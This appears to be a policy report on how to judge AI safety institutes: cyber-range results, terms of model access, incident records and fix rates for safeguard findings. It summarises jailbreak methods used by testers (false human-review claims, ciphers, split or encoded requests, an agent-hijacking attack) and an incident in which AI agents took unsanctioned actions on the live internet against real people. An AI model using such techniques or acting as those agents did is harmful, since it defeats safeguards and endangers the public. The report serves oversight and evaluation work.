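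AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, and announced the results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The earlier ranges contained a deliberate route for attackers, but this one didn't. AISI gave the models a single goal, administrative control of the research part of the network, and left them to find a way to achieve it.

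Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the work took five months and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. The Jakarta Post quoted AISI as writing, "It was solved the first time we used it." GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

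The speed of progress made this likely. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it roughly doubles in the five months spent building a range. A range that is slightly too hard for the best model when work starts may be solvable by the time it is finished. AISI, which has already guessed wrong once, now has to design ranges for models that don't exist yet.

AISI got this result after switching off the models' safeguards, on a network that nobody was defending. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quoted AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". AISI described the findings as a lower bound on what the models can do, which is reasonable for an attacker who is already inside the network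 but not for one starting outside, because AISI didn't test that. It plans to test both positions in the next version.

Zero Energy still revealed a difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol that an easier test would have missed. The security company Irregular had assessed GPT-6 Astra in September, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent, but on Zero Energy GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into Irregular's fully hardened targets, so the model's success against AISI's hardened network may be partly due to the configuration error or to differences between the two tests.

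A count of models tested would go up by the same amount whether AISI used Zero Energy or a test that every model passed. An institute could also publish its headroom, the share of its tests in each risk area on which the best model scores below some level, such as 90 per cent. It could also publish how long each test lasted before a model solved it. Zero Energy lasted no time at all, though AISI had expected to use it for months. A short life is not in itself a failure, since the Zero Energy results were a surprise and AISI gave them to the Prime Minister before publishing them. But if models solved several tests in a row as quickly, that would show the institute was falling behind.

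### When testing causes harm

The count also omits the risks of testing. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests. Eight months later AISI disclosed that AI agents had shown both during one of its evaluations.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August 2026, describes a cyber exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could really do. It admitted that it hadn't reconsidered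 these choices quickly enough as models improved.

AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It promised tighter internet controls, monitoring during each run and checks that tasks could be solved as intended. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. AISI had resumed its riskiest cyber tests by the time it reported on Zero Energy, which it ran with the internet off.

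The minister responsible, Narayan, told The Indian Express that identifying new behaviour like this was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". He has a point, because developers and other governments needed to know that models could behave this way. But AISI learned it by exposing members of the public to risk without their agreement. In September it studied similar behaviour by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, where no member of the public was at risk. The July incident probably showed AISI what to simulate, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests that an institute can learn much the same thing more safely.

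An evaluator shouldn't subtract incidents from the number of tests, because there is no sensible way to decide how many tests an incident cancels out. The 122 runs should count towards AISI's testing, and the incident belongs in a separate safety record. This record would include the share of runs with unsanctioned actions, both overall and by model. The overall share here was 8 per cent. Nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions involved Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, so the share for that model was about 21 per cent.

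The record should also include response time, measured from the start of the incident as well as from its discovery, because an institute that reports only the time from discovery has little reason to discover problems sooner. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, so up to three days passed between the first action and the response. General security monitoring eventually caught it, and AISI had nothing in place to watch the evaluation as it ran.

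The scoring also must not discourage institutes from admitting mistakes. AISI notified the people affected, published its account of the incident and said it would work with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on an independent review. If every disclosed incident lowered an institute's score, its staff would have a reason to look less hard for incidents and disclose less about them. A better rule would penalise an incident much more heavily if outsiders found it first.

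Pauses in testing also need careful counting. Suppose 20 releases qualify in a year and the institute tests 12, is refused access to 5 and misses 3 because it has stopped testing to fix its security. Its coverage rate is 60 per cent, and without the pause it might have been 75. If evaluators blame the institute for all eight missing tests, its director will be tempted to restart too early. If they drop the three paused releases from the denominator, an institute could call any gap a security pause. The simplest approach is to keep all 20 in the denominator and publish how many were tested, refused and paused, with a dated reason for each pause that an outside auditor can check.

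### The case for and against the count

The best argument for counting models is that the number is available as soon as testing ends, whereas developers may take weeks to correct a fault and a reduction in risk may never be visible. Members of Parliament can understand the number and ask for it every year. The count would also be hard to dispute if institutes named every model, because a developer could contradict a false claim. AISI and CAISI name only some of the models they test, so the public currently has to trust their totals.

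A falling count is also an early warning that an institute is losing access to models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was unavailable to any organisation outside the United States. A coverage rate based on a published list would have shown this gap, but a running total of "more than 30" could not have.

The main objection to the count is that it would encourage the wrong behaviour if ministers used it to judge an institute. Five months of work on Zero Energy added very little to AISI's total. A director who wanted the highest count would have kept using the old ranges, run them quickly on every minor update, and avoided arguments with developers over longer access. All of these would raise the count and make the institute worse at finding out what models can do. So a government should investigate when the coverage rate falls but shouldn't reward an institute simply for testing more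 models.

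## Judging the terms of access to models

The number of tests also doesn't show how much access the testers had. One institute might only type questions into a chat window, while another tests the model with its safeguards off and can read its reasoning. An evaluator has to grade the access itself to capture this difference.

### What each level of access shows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time to test it. The scheme is meant for outside evaluators in general, but it suits institutes well.

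The lowest level of access is the public interface that customers use. Testers can use it to learn what ordinary users can get from the model. But if the model doesn't explain how to make a nerve agent, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few results for reliable statistics.

Testing a version of the model without safeguards removes this confusion. The developer either turns off the filters that screen requests and answers, or supplies a model that was never trained to refuse. The tester can then estimate what an attacker would get after bypassing the safeguards.

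Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often can't see all of it. A tester who sees the full text has a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it, declined or held back on purpose. The text is helpful evidence but not proof, because it may not match how the model reached its answer.

All of this is still black-box access, meaning that testers can question a model and read its output but can't look inside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Its main weakness is that nobody can try every possible request. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts,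 which attackers around the world could easily make.

Grey-box access helps with this problem by giving the tester some of the model's internal numbers, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. The tester can use these to calculate the chance of that dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear, but only for wordings the tester thinks to check. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning, and it matters most for models that customers will be able to modify.

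With white-box access, testers can see and change the model's internal workings, so they can look for hidden behaviour that no question has triggered. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of open-weight models in which these methods found dangerous capabilities that questioning had missed entirely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had used these methods on a closed model. Developers have reason to hesitate, since someone with this much access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. They can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface or on site.

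Information about the model helps testers decide what to test and how to interpret the results. If they know which dangerous subjects were in the training data, they can guess what the model may have learned. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can reveal that the model failed a test because it had been told not to answer.

Access to a company's staff and documents is the hardest kind to judge from outside. When METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results. This is useful but much weaker than letting METR read the internal reports. AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches" among the benefits of working with developers, but doesn't list which documents it can read or which staff it can question.

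More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities, for example, give steadier results from fewer attempts, which helps a tester who is short of time. But Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind can't fully replace another. Even a complete description of the training data would only slightly help a tester who is questioning the model to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.

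Time is often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mostly find obvious faults. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. But AISI and the British testing company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a 20-day test, though, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

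Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels. Access Level 1 is black-box access with basic information, which they think might suit a minor update. Access Level 2 adds grey-box access and more detail, for models considerably more capable than earlier ones. Access Level 3 is white-box access with nearly full information, for cases where the decision to release depends on the test. Even Level 1 includes at least 20 working days, so AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short to meet it. The levels are the researchers' reading of the Code, based on public information, and companies may give some testers more access than they disclose.

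### Six terms to grade

The depth of an institute's access is a poor guide to whether it will get access next time or what it can do with the results. An evaluator should therefore also grade five other terms: the legal basis, the time before release, the right to publish, the right to share results with other governments, and what happens if a developer refuses. The scale below grades each term from 0 to 3.

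| Term | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No agreement | Informal, case by case | Written but voluntary | Law lets the institute demand access |
| Depth | Public version only | Black-box, safeguards off | Grey-box | White-box |
| Time before release | None | Under 10 working days | 10 to 19 working days | 20 or more working days |
| Publishing results | Never | Only with the developer's consent | Freely, after removing agreed secrets | The institute alone decides |
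| Sharing with other governments | Never | Only with the developer's consent | With partners named in advance | The institute alone decides |
| Refusal by a developer | Nothing happens | The public learns of it | The developer must also give reasons | An authority can fine the developer or delay the release |

A higher grade means the institute has more control, which isn't always safer. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes shouldn't by default share test results with the whole international network before a model is released, because a leak could help a rival or an attacker and developers might stop cooperating. She leaves the sharing of results after release to judgement, and considers evaluation standards safe to share. So an institute with a 3 for sharing might, and should, use that freedom very rarely.

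Three rules make the scale harder to skew. The evaluator should base the grade on the written terms if they are public. If they aren't, the evaluator can use a documented case and mark the grade with an asterisk. If there is neither, the evaluator enters a question mark instead of guessing. The total then becomes a range, with each question mark counted as 0 for the low end and 3 for the high end.

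More than one person should do the grading. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a similar four-step scale, from "failing" to "strong", and applies the same questions to every case. Its author did all the rating alone and warned that another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline cases. He published the evidence behind each rating so that critics could challenge individual grades.

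### Grades for the UK, the US and the EU

The table applies the scale to the British and American institutes and to the EU's Code.

| Term | UK (AISI) | US (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Depth | 2* | 2* | 1 |
| Time before release | 1* | ? | 3 |
| Publishing results | ? | ? | – |
| Sharing with other governments | ? | ? | – |
| Refusal by a developer | 0 | 0 | – |
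| Total | 5 to 11 out of 18 | 4 to 13 out of 18 | 6 out of 9 |

The British government has written agreements with several developers, but Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with them. The grade of 2 for depth is based on work on safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary projects with the two institutes in October 2025. Charnock and colleagues add that the companies gave the institutes several versions of their safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and the scores their filters assigned to requests. This is one kind of test with two developers, so the grade may be too generous for the rest of AISI's work.

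Publishing and sharing have question marks because the government hasn't published the detailed terms. According to the AI Security Institute, the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share access to models, but a deal between governments doesn't show what the developers allow.

The UK's 0 for refusal is the most debatable grade. The public has sometimes learned of a refusal, but usually from the press. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Voters can't identify uncooperative developers if ministers won't say which companies have given access.

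The American agreements are also voluntary. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, a 2026 executive order adds a "voluntary" preview in which the US government sees certain models before any other trusted partner does. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, so outsiders can't list the models that the government should have seen.

The American score of 0 for refusal is formally correct but probably understates the government's power. In June 2026 the US temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreign users. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links to its earlier report that Anthropic ended the dispute by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government more early access. A developer that knows this could happen again may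 find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" test. The British government has no comparable power over American companies.

Unlike the other columns, the EU column covers only the Code, which describes what companies should give outside evaluators. These evaluators needn't work for a government, so the three terms about a bargain with a government don't fit. Charnock and colleagues think the Code requires at least black-box access, including to versions with few safeguards. The column leaves out the powers that the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, so the 2 for legal basis is probably too low.

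The British and American ranges overlap so much that nobody can rank the two institutes. The width of each range still shows how much that government keeps secret. The American range is nine points wide and the British is six. Either government could narrow its range with almost no downside by publishing the terms without naming the models.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

Events in September and October 2026 tested whether such grades predict anything. AISI's access to American models had looked secure in late August, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had access. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release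 testing.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The American official defended it by saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

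A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week asking other governments to give AISI a leading role in AI safety.

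Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the story broke. The request might have stopped AISI from testing any of the three before release, or it might have had no effect on those tests. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so there is no official count of the tests it missed.

The request was for a delay, but a delay can have the same effect as a permanent ban. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 14 days and the American review takes 10. AISI then has four days with the model instead of 14. If the review takes 15 days, AISI gets no access before the release.

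On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give AISI early access without angering the White House, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that Britain would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the change, and he gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

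The announcement proved less than it seemed to. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan named only one model as being under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House, however, had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. When reporters asked if the access would last, Narayan answered that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

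*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and the American official's remark suggests that the policy was older still. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. But if no developer had a model ready for testing in late September, AISI may have lost very little.

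### What the interruption means for the indicator

The British grades for written terms would have been the same on 23 September, 30 September and 12 October, because the agreements remained in place and voluntary, and a refusal still had no consequences. Only the grade for time could have dropped, and that would have required somebody to publish which models AISI missed.

The institute therefore needs to publish a record of interruptions alongside the scale, giving the first and last day of each, the developers involved, who made the decision, which models it tested late or not at all, and how the interruption ended. Counting only the days lost can understate an interruption's effect. Seventeen days is less than 5 per cent of a year, so AISI could claim that its access was intact for 95 per cent of 2026. But if 4 of a year's 20 qualifying releases fell in those 17 days and the institute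 missed them all, it would have had access to only 80 per cent of the year's releases.

The interruption also shows why a government shouldn't treat a signed agreement as a success in itself. An agreement is an output, like a published report. Access that continues when a powerful government objects is closer to an outcome, because it depends on how companies and officials behave when they have a reason to act differently. By that standard, AISI did poorly in September and better in October.

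Neither month is strong evidence of how well AISI did its job. As far as outsiders know, AISI did nothing to cause the White House request, and a minister's lobbying seems to have done more to end it than AISI's scientists did. AISI's reputation may have made the lobbying easier, but there is no public evidence either way. An evaluator should record who caused each loss and recovery of access, and judge the institute only on what it controls. The rest still matters to the government that pays for the institute, because the institute can't test models it can't get, whoever is at fault.

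### Whether legal powers would do better

The obvious response to the interruption is to give AISI a legal right to access. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent on 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute had also called in July for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

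The best argument for the voluntary system is its speed. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* warned that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber attacks than any model it had assessed before. According to Westminster Brief, a minister later told the House of Lords that AISI was one of very few organisations able to study Mythos and Fable before release. A legal process with formal notices and appeals might have taken longer than the whole test.

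Another argument is that access depends partly on trust. A law can force a company to hand over a document, but an institute can only ask for documents it knows exist. Thurnherr points out that companies that stop trusting an institute may withhold whatever the law doesn't require. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily shared detailed information about their safeguards, going well beyond a basic test.

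These are good arguments, but they come from cases in which the developer wanted the test, so they don't show what happens when a developer refuses. It also isn't clear that a legal power would make willing developers less open, since a government could keep the power in reserve and use it only after a refusal. Giving the power to a separate regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests, would let AISI's staff keep a cooperative relationship with the companies.

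A British law probably wouldn't have prevented the interruption, though. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States, so it had no British sales to lose. If the White House asks an American company for one thing and British law requires another, the company may release its model in Britain later or not at all. Legal powers would help more against a reluctant developer than against a foreign government.

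If Parliament legislates, evaluators should compare all six grades before and after. A new law would raise the grade for legal basis from 2 to 3. If developers responded by offering only the minimum, the grade for depth might fall from 2 to 1. The total would stay the same, but AISI's testers would have less access to each model.

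## Checking whether developers acted on the findings

Good access lets an institute find faults, but users are safer only if developers correct them. The fix rate, the share of findings that the developer verifiably corrected, therefore comes closest of the indicators to measuring an outcome.

The hard part of the definition is "verifiably", because a developer can announce a fix after blocking only the one example it was sent. To count fixes properly, the institute has to follow each finding from the first report until a second test confirms the fix.

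### Following a finding

The most detailed public account of a finding covers two flaws that CAISI discovered in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI, an attacker could sometimes have used them to take over the systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites.

CAISI's team at first thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. They then got past those protections by adding an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material the agent reads. If CAISI had reported the flaws before doing this, OpenAI could reasonably have given them a low priority.

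CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI published its account on 12 September, about two months after the work, but did not mention whether CAISI attacked the corrected product again. Outsiders therefore cannot count these as verified fixes under the strict definition. The fixes are probably real, though. Thirteen days later, in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI's parent agency, NIST, credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", which it would be unlikely to do if the attack still worked.

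An institute that wanted to calculate a fix rate would need a record like this for every finding.

| Step | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Date, model version, severity, how to reproduce the fault | The institute splits one fault into several findings |
| Response | Date, and whether the developer accepts, disputes or refuses | The developer acknowledges the report and does nothing |
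| Change | What the developer altered | The change blocks only the reported example |
| Retest | Date, version, and whether the attack or variations on it still work | The institute retests a version that customers never get |
| Publication | Result, date, and the reason for withholding anything | Only the successes appear |

The institute should rate the severity of each finding before the developer responds. Otherwise its staff will be tempted to downgrade whatever the developer refuses to fix. Severity should also depend on what a real attacker could do. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, it could read the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures would be much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. A jailbreak that depends on these advantages is less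 urgent than one that anybody can copy from a website.

Some findings don't belong in the fix rate. If an institute reports that a model can break into a company's network, the developer can't patch that ability like a bug, but it can add safeguards, restrict access to the model or delay the release. The institute should record these responses separately, because a count that mixes them with corrected jailbreaks would mean very little.

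### What developers changed in 2025 and 2026

AISI's longest documented series of fixes also involved OpenAI. From May 2025, it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again.

OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from this work. Some led to engineering changes to the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to more training for the classifiers that detect harmful content. One group of faults let users get harmful material into or out of the system without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the settings responsible. OpenAI wrote that it had "triaged" the reports, meaning sorted them by urgency, but did not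 say how many led to a fix.

OpenAI also reported AISI's opinion that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. This is better evidence than a list of patches because it concerns the whole system after the changes. It would be better still if it came directly from AISI, but AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short post that gives no figures and refers readers to the companies for details.

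Anthropic published its version on the same day. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks by both institutes on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection of both.

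Another universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way that the usual detection missed. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, not just that example. In a simple tally of fixes, this change would count the same as the patch for false claims of human review, although it probably protected against far more attacks.

Anthropic was still working on the last example. The institutes had built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic wrote that it was using the result to improve its safeguards. Anthropic had therefore finished acting on four of its five examples, but the overall fix rate could be much higher or lower than 80 per cent, because Anthropic chose the examples and did not give the total number of findings.

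The most useful case from 2026 is AISI's test of the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, even in multi-step agentic use. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from verifying that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

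If a developer has changed its system but nobody has completed a retest, an evaluator should record the finding as "changed but unverified", not as fixed or ignored. The finding should stay in the denominator until the retest is complete. If institutes dropped such cases, a developer could improve its record by making retests difficult.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested versions of GPT-5.5 slightly different from the one released. It planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences, according to OpenAI's system card, the company's published report on the model's testing. Institutes could make such retests standard by agreeing a date for them before testing begins.

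Almost everything public about the 2025 fixes comes from two companies that want to look responsive. The statements by NIST and AISI add some credibility, but both agencies cited the company posts as the evidence. An evaluator should therefore treat the accounts of OpenAI's fixes by OpenAI, NIST and AISI as a single source that two agencies have endorsed.

### What the government has claimed

In March 2026 an MP asked how AISI learns about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure. Narayan replied on 27 March that AISI's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had "addressed prior to release".

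Narayan's claim is stronger than a count of faults found, because it's about what companies did and when. The published cases make it plausible, but he gave no number, severity or total, and "addressed" could include a partial fix. He also said nothing about the vulnerabilities that companies addressed later or never. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that government testers found weaknesses in its classifiers both before and after release. The minister's statement would be true whether companies addressed 30 vulnerabilities out of 35 or 30 out of 300.

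Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" in pre-release tests and link the claim to DSIT's annual report, but the report's account of AISI's performance gives no count of vulnerabilities. The phrase matches Beaumont's claim about AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The figure is believable, since OpenAI alone counted more than a dozen reports. But it is AISI's own claim about its work in one risk area, and it counts faults that AISI found. The evidence doesn't support quoting it as a departmental statistic or as the number of faults that companies fixed.

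### Whether safeguards have become harder to break

If developers act on findings, their safeguards should become harder to break. The AI Security Institute has measured this by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its Trends Report compares two leading models released six months apart. For the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. For the newer one, an expert had to invent an attack, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

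The first attack got the model to comply with 98 per cent of the harmful requests and the second with 89 per cent, so both were serious and about equally effective. The comparison still rests on only two measurements, though, and both concern biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else.

AISI also didn't name the models or say whether one company made both. In another comparison, AISI found that a universal jailbreak for one company's recent model took 30 minutes, while another company's took about ten times as long. If the two models in the 40-fold comparison came from different companies, much of the rise could reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time.

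Protection also varies widely between models and types of request. An expert needed five hours to break one model's biological safeguards but only 10 minutes to break its safeguards against another category of harmful request. Breaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. An institute could report great progress or almost none, depending on which of these tests it chose to repeat every year.

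It is also unclear who caused the 40-fold rise. AISI credited several measures that companies took, such as new training methods, extra monitoring and faster correction of universal jailbreaks. Its own findings may have helped companies correct jailbreaks faster. But OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report jailbreaks. Nobody has published a way to divide the improvement among these efforts, and developers might have found some of the faults without AISI.

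Safeguards don't seem to improve automatically as models get smarter. AISI analysed results from a public competition to attack AI agents and found that general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. It concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort companies put into safeguards. An institute could influence that effort, but so could customers, journalists and a company's own safety staff.

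AISI also reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Developers may still have acted on its findings, since a developer can fix every jailbreak on one model and then release a new model with new weaknesses, and skilled testers with special access will usually find something. The result does not prove that AISI is effective either, since attacks that were already public worked on some of the models. The time needed to find a jailbreak is a better measure than whether one can be found, provided that testers with similar skill and access attack the same categories every year.

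### Calculating the rate

In the earlier invented example, an institute reported 40 jailbreaks and the developer fixed 30, a fix rate of 75 per cent. If 8 of the 40 were severe, the rate would be the same whether the developer fixed all 8 or none of them.

| | Severe | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Developer says it fixed | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Passed the institute's retest | 3 | 27 | 30 |
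| Still fixed six months later | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Fix rate after the retest | 37.5% | 84.4% | 75% |

The developer fixed most of the less severe faults but fewer than half of the severe ones. This could be because severe faults are often harder to correct, but a minister who saw only the 75 per cent figure would misjudge the risk.

The percentage the institute reported would also depend on which row it used. It would report 90 per cent if it took the developer's word, but 65 per cent, or 25 per cent for severe faults, if it waited six months and tested again. An institute should publish the counts behind each percentage, because one more fix would raise a severe-fault rate of 37.5 per cent to 50 per cent.

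The institute also has to decide when to count fixes. If it counts them on 31 December, a fault reported the day before will almost certainly still be open. A fairer method is to check each finding a fixed time after the report, such as 90 days, and record separately whether the developer fixed it before the model's release.

### Two agencies that track their own advice

Other public bodies have faced this problem for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and operators, who don't have to comply. But federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer the board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board then judges whether each response is acceptable.

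The NTSB's acceptance rate is the share of closed recommendations on which it judged the action taken acceptable. Over the board's lifetime, the rate has been a little over 80 per cent. Its main weakness is that it excludes open recommendations, so it can stay high while an important proposal waits for years. American railways finished installing technology that automatically stops trains in 2020, about half a century after the board first called for such a system.

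The rate also depends on the NTSB's own judgment of responses to its advice, and a low rate doesn't always mean the recipient acted badly. Unlike the aviation regulator, the NTSB doesn't have to weigh the cost of what it recommends, so the regulator can have good reasons to refuse. A developer might also have a good reason to refuse a fix, for example if it would stop biologists from using a model for ordinary research. The institute should record the reason but still count the fault as unfixed, since the risk remains.

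The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, uses a stricter denominator. Its implementation rate is the share of the recommendations it made four years earlier that agencies have since carried out. It chose four years because it found that agencies rarely implement a recommendation after that. The rate was 70 to 77 per cent in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, below GAO's target of 80 per cent.

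Waiting four years gives agencies a fair chance to act, but it means the figure describes old advice. A four-year wait would make the figure almost useless for an AI institute, because the model in question would probably be obsolete. The rate also counts a minor change in paperwork the same as a reform that saves billions, although GAO partly makes up for this by writing to agency heads about the open recommendations it considers most important.

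The two methods give different results for the same work. In the example above, the developer refused to fix 4 of the 40 faults, and another 6 failed the retest and remain open. The NTSB's method excludes the open faults, giving 30 out of 34, or 88 per cent. GAO's method includes them, giving 75 per cent. An AI institute should use GAO's denominator with a much shorter deadline and copy the requirement for a written reply. Without legal powers, it would have to put that requirement into its agreements with developers.

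Unlike AI institutes, both agencies can also publish most of their recommendations and the replies. Journalists and legislators can therefore check whether the NTSB was right to accept a response, but nobody outside government and the companies can do this for most of AISI's findings.

### Ways the rate can mislead

The easiest way for an institute to raise its fix rate is to report faults that are easy to fix. If the institute in the example reported 20 more trivial faults and the developer fixed them all, the rate would rise from 75 to 83 per cent, while the rate for severe faults would stay at 37.5 per cent. A very high rate can therefore be a bad sign. An institute that reports a deep problem with how a company monitors its models may wait a year for a response, but that report may still be more valuable than a hundred minor fixes.

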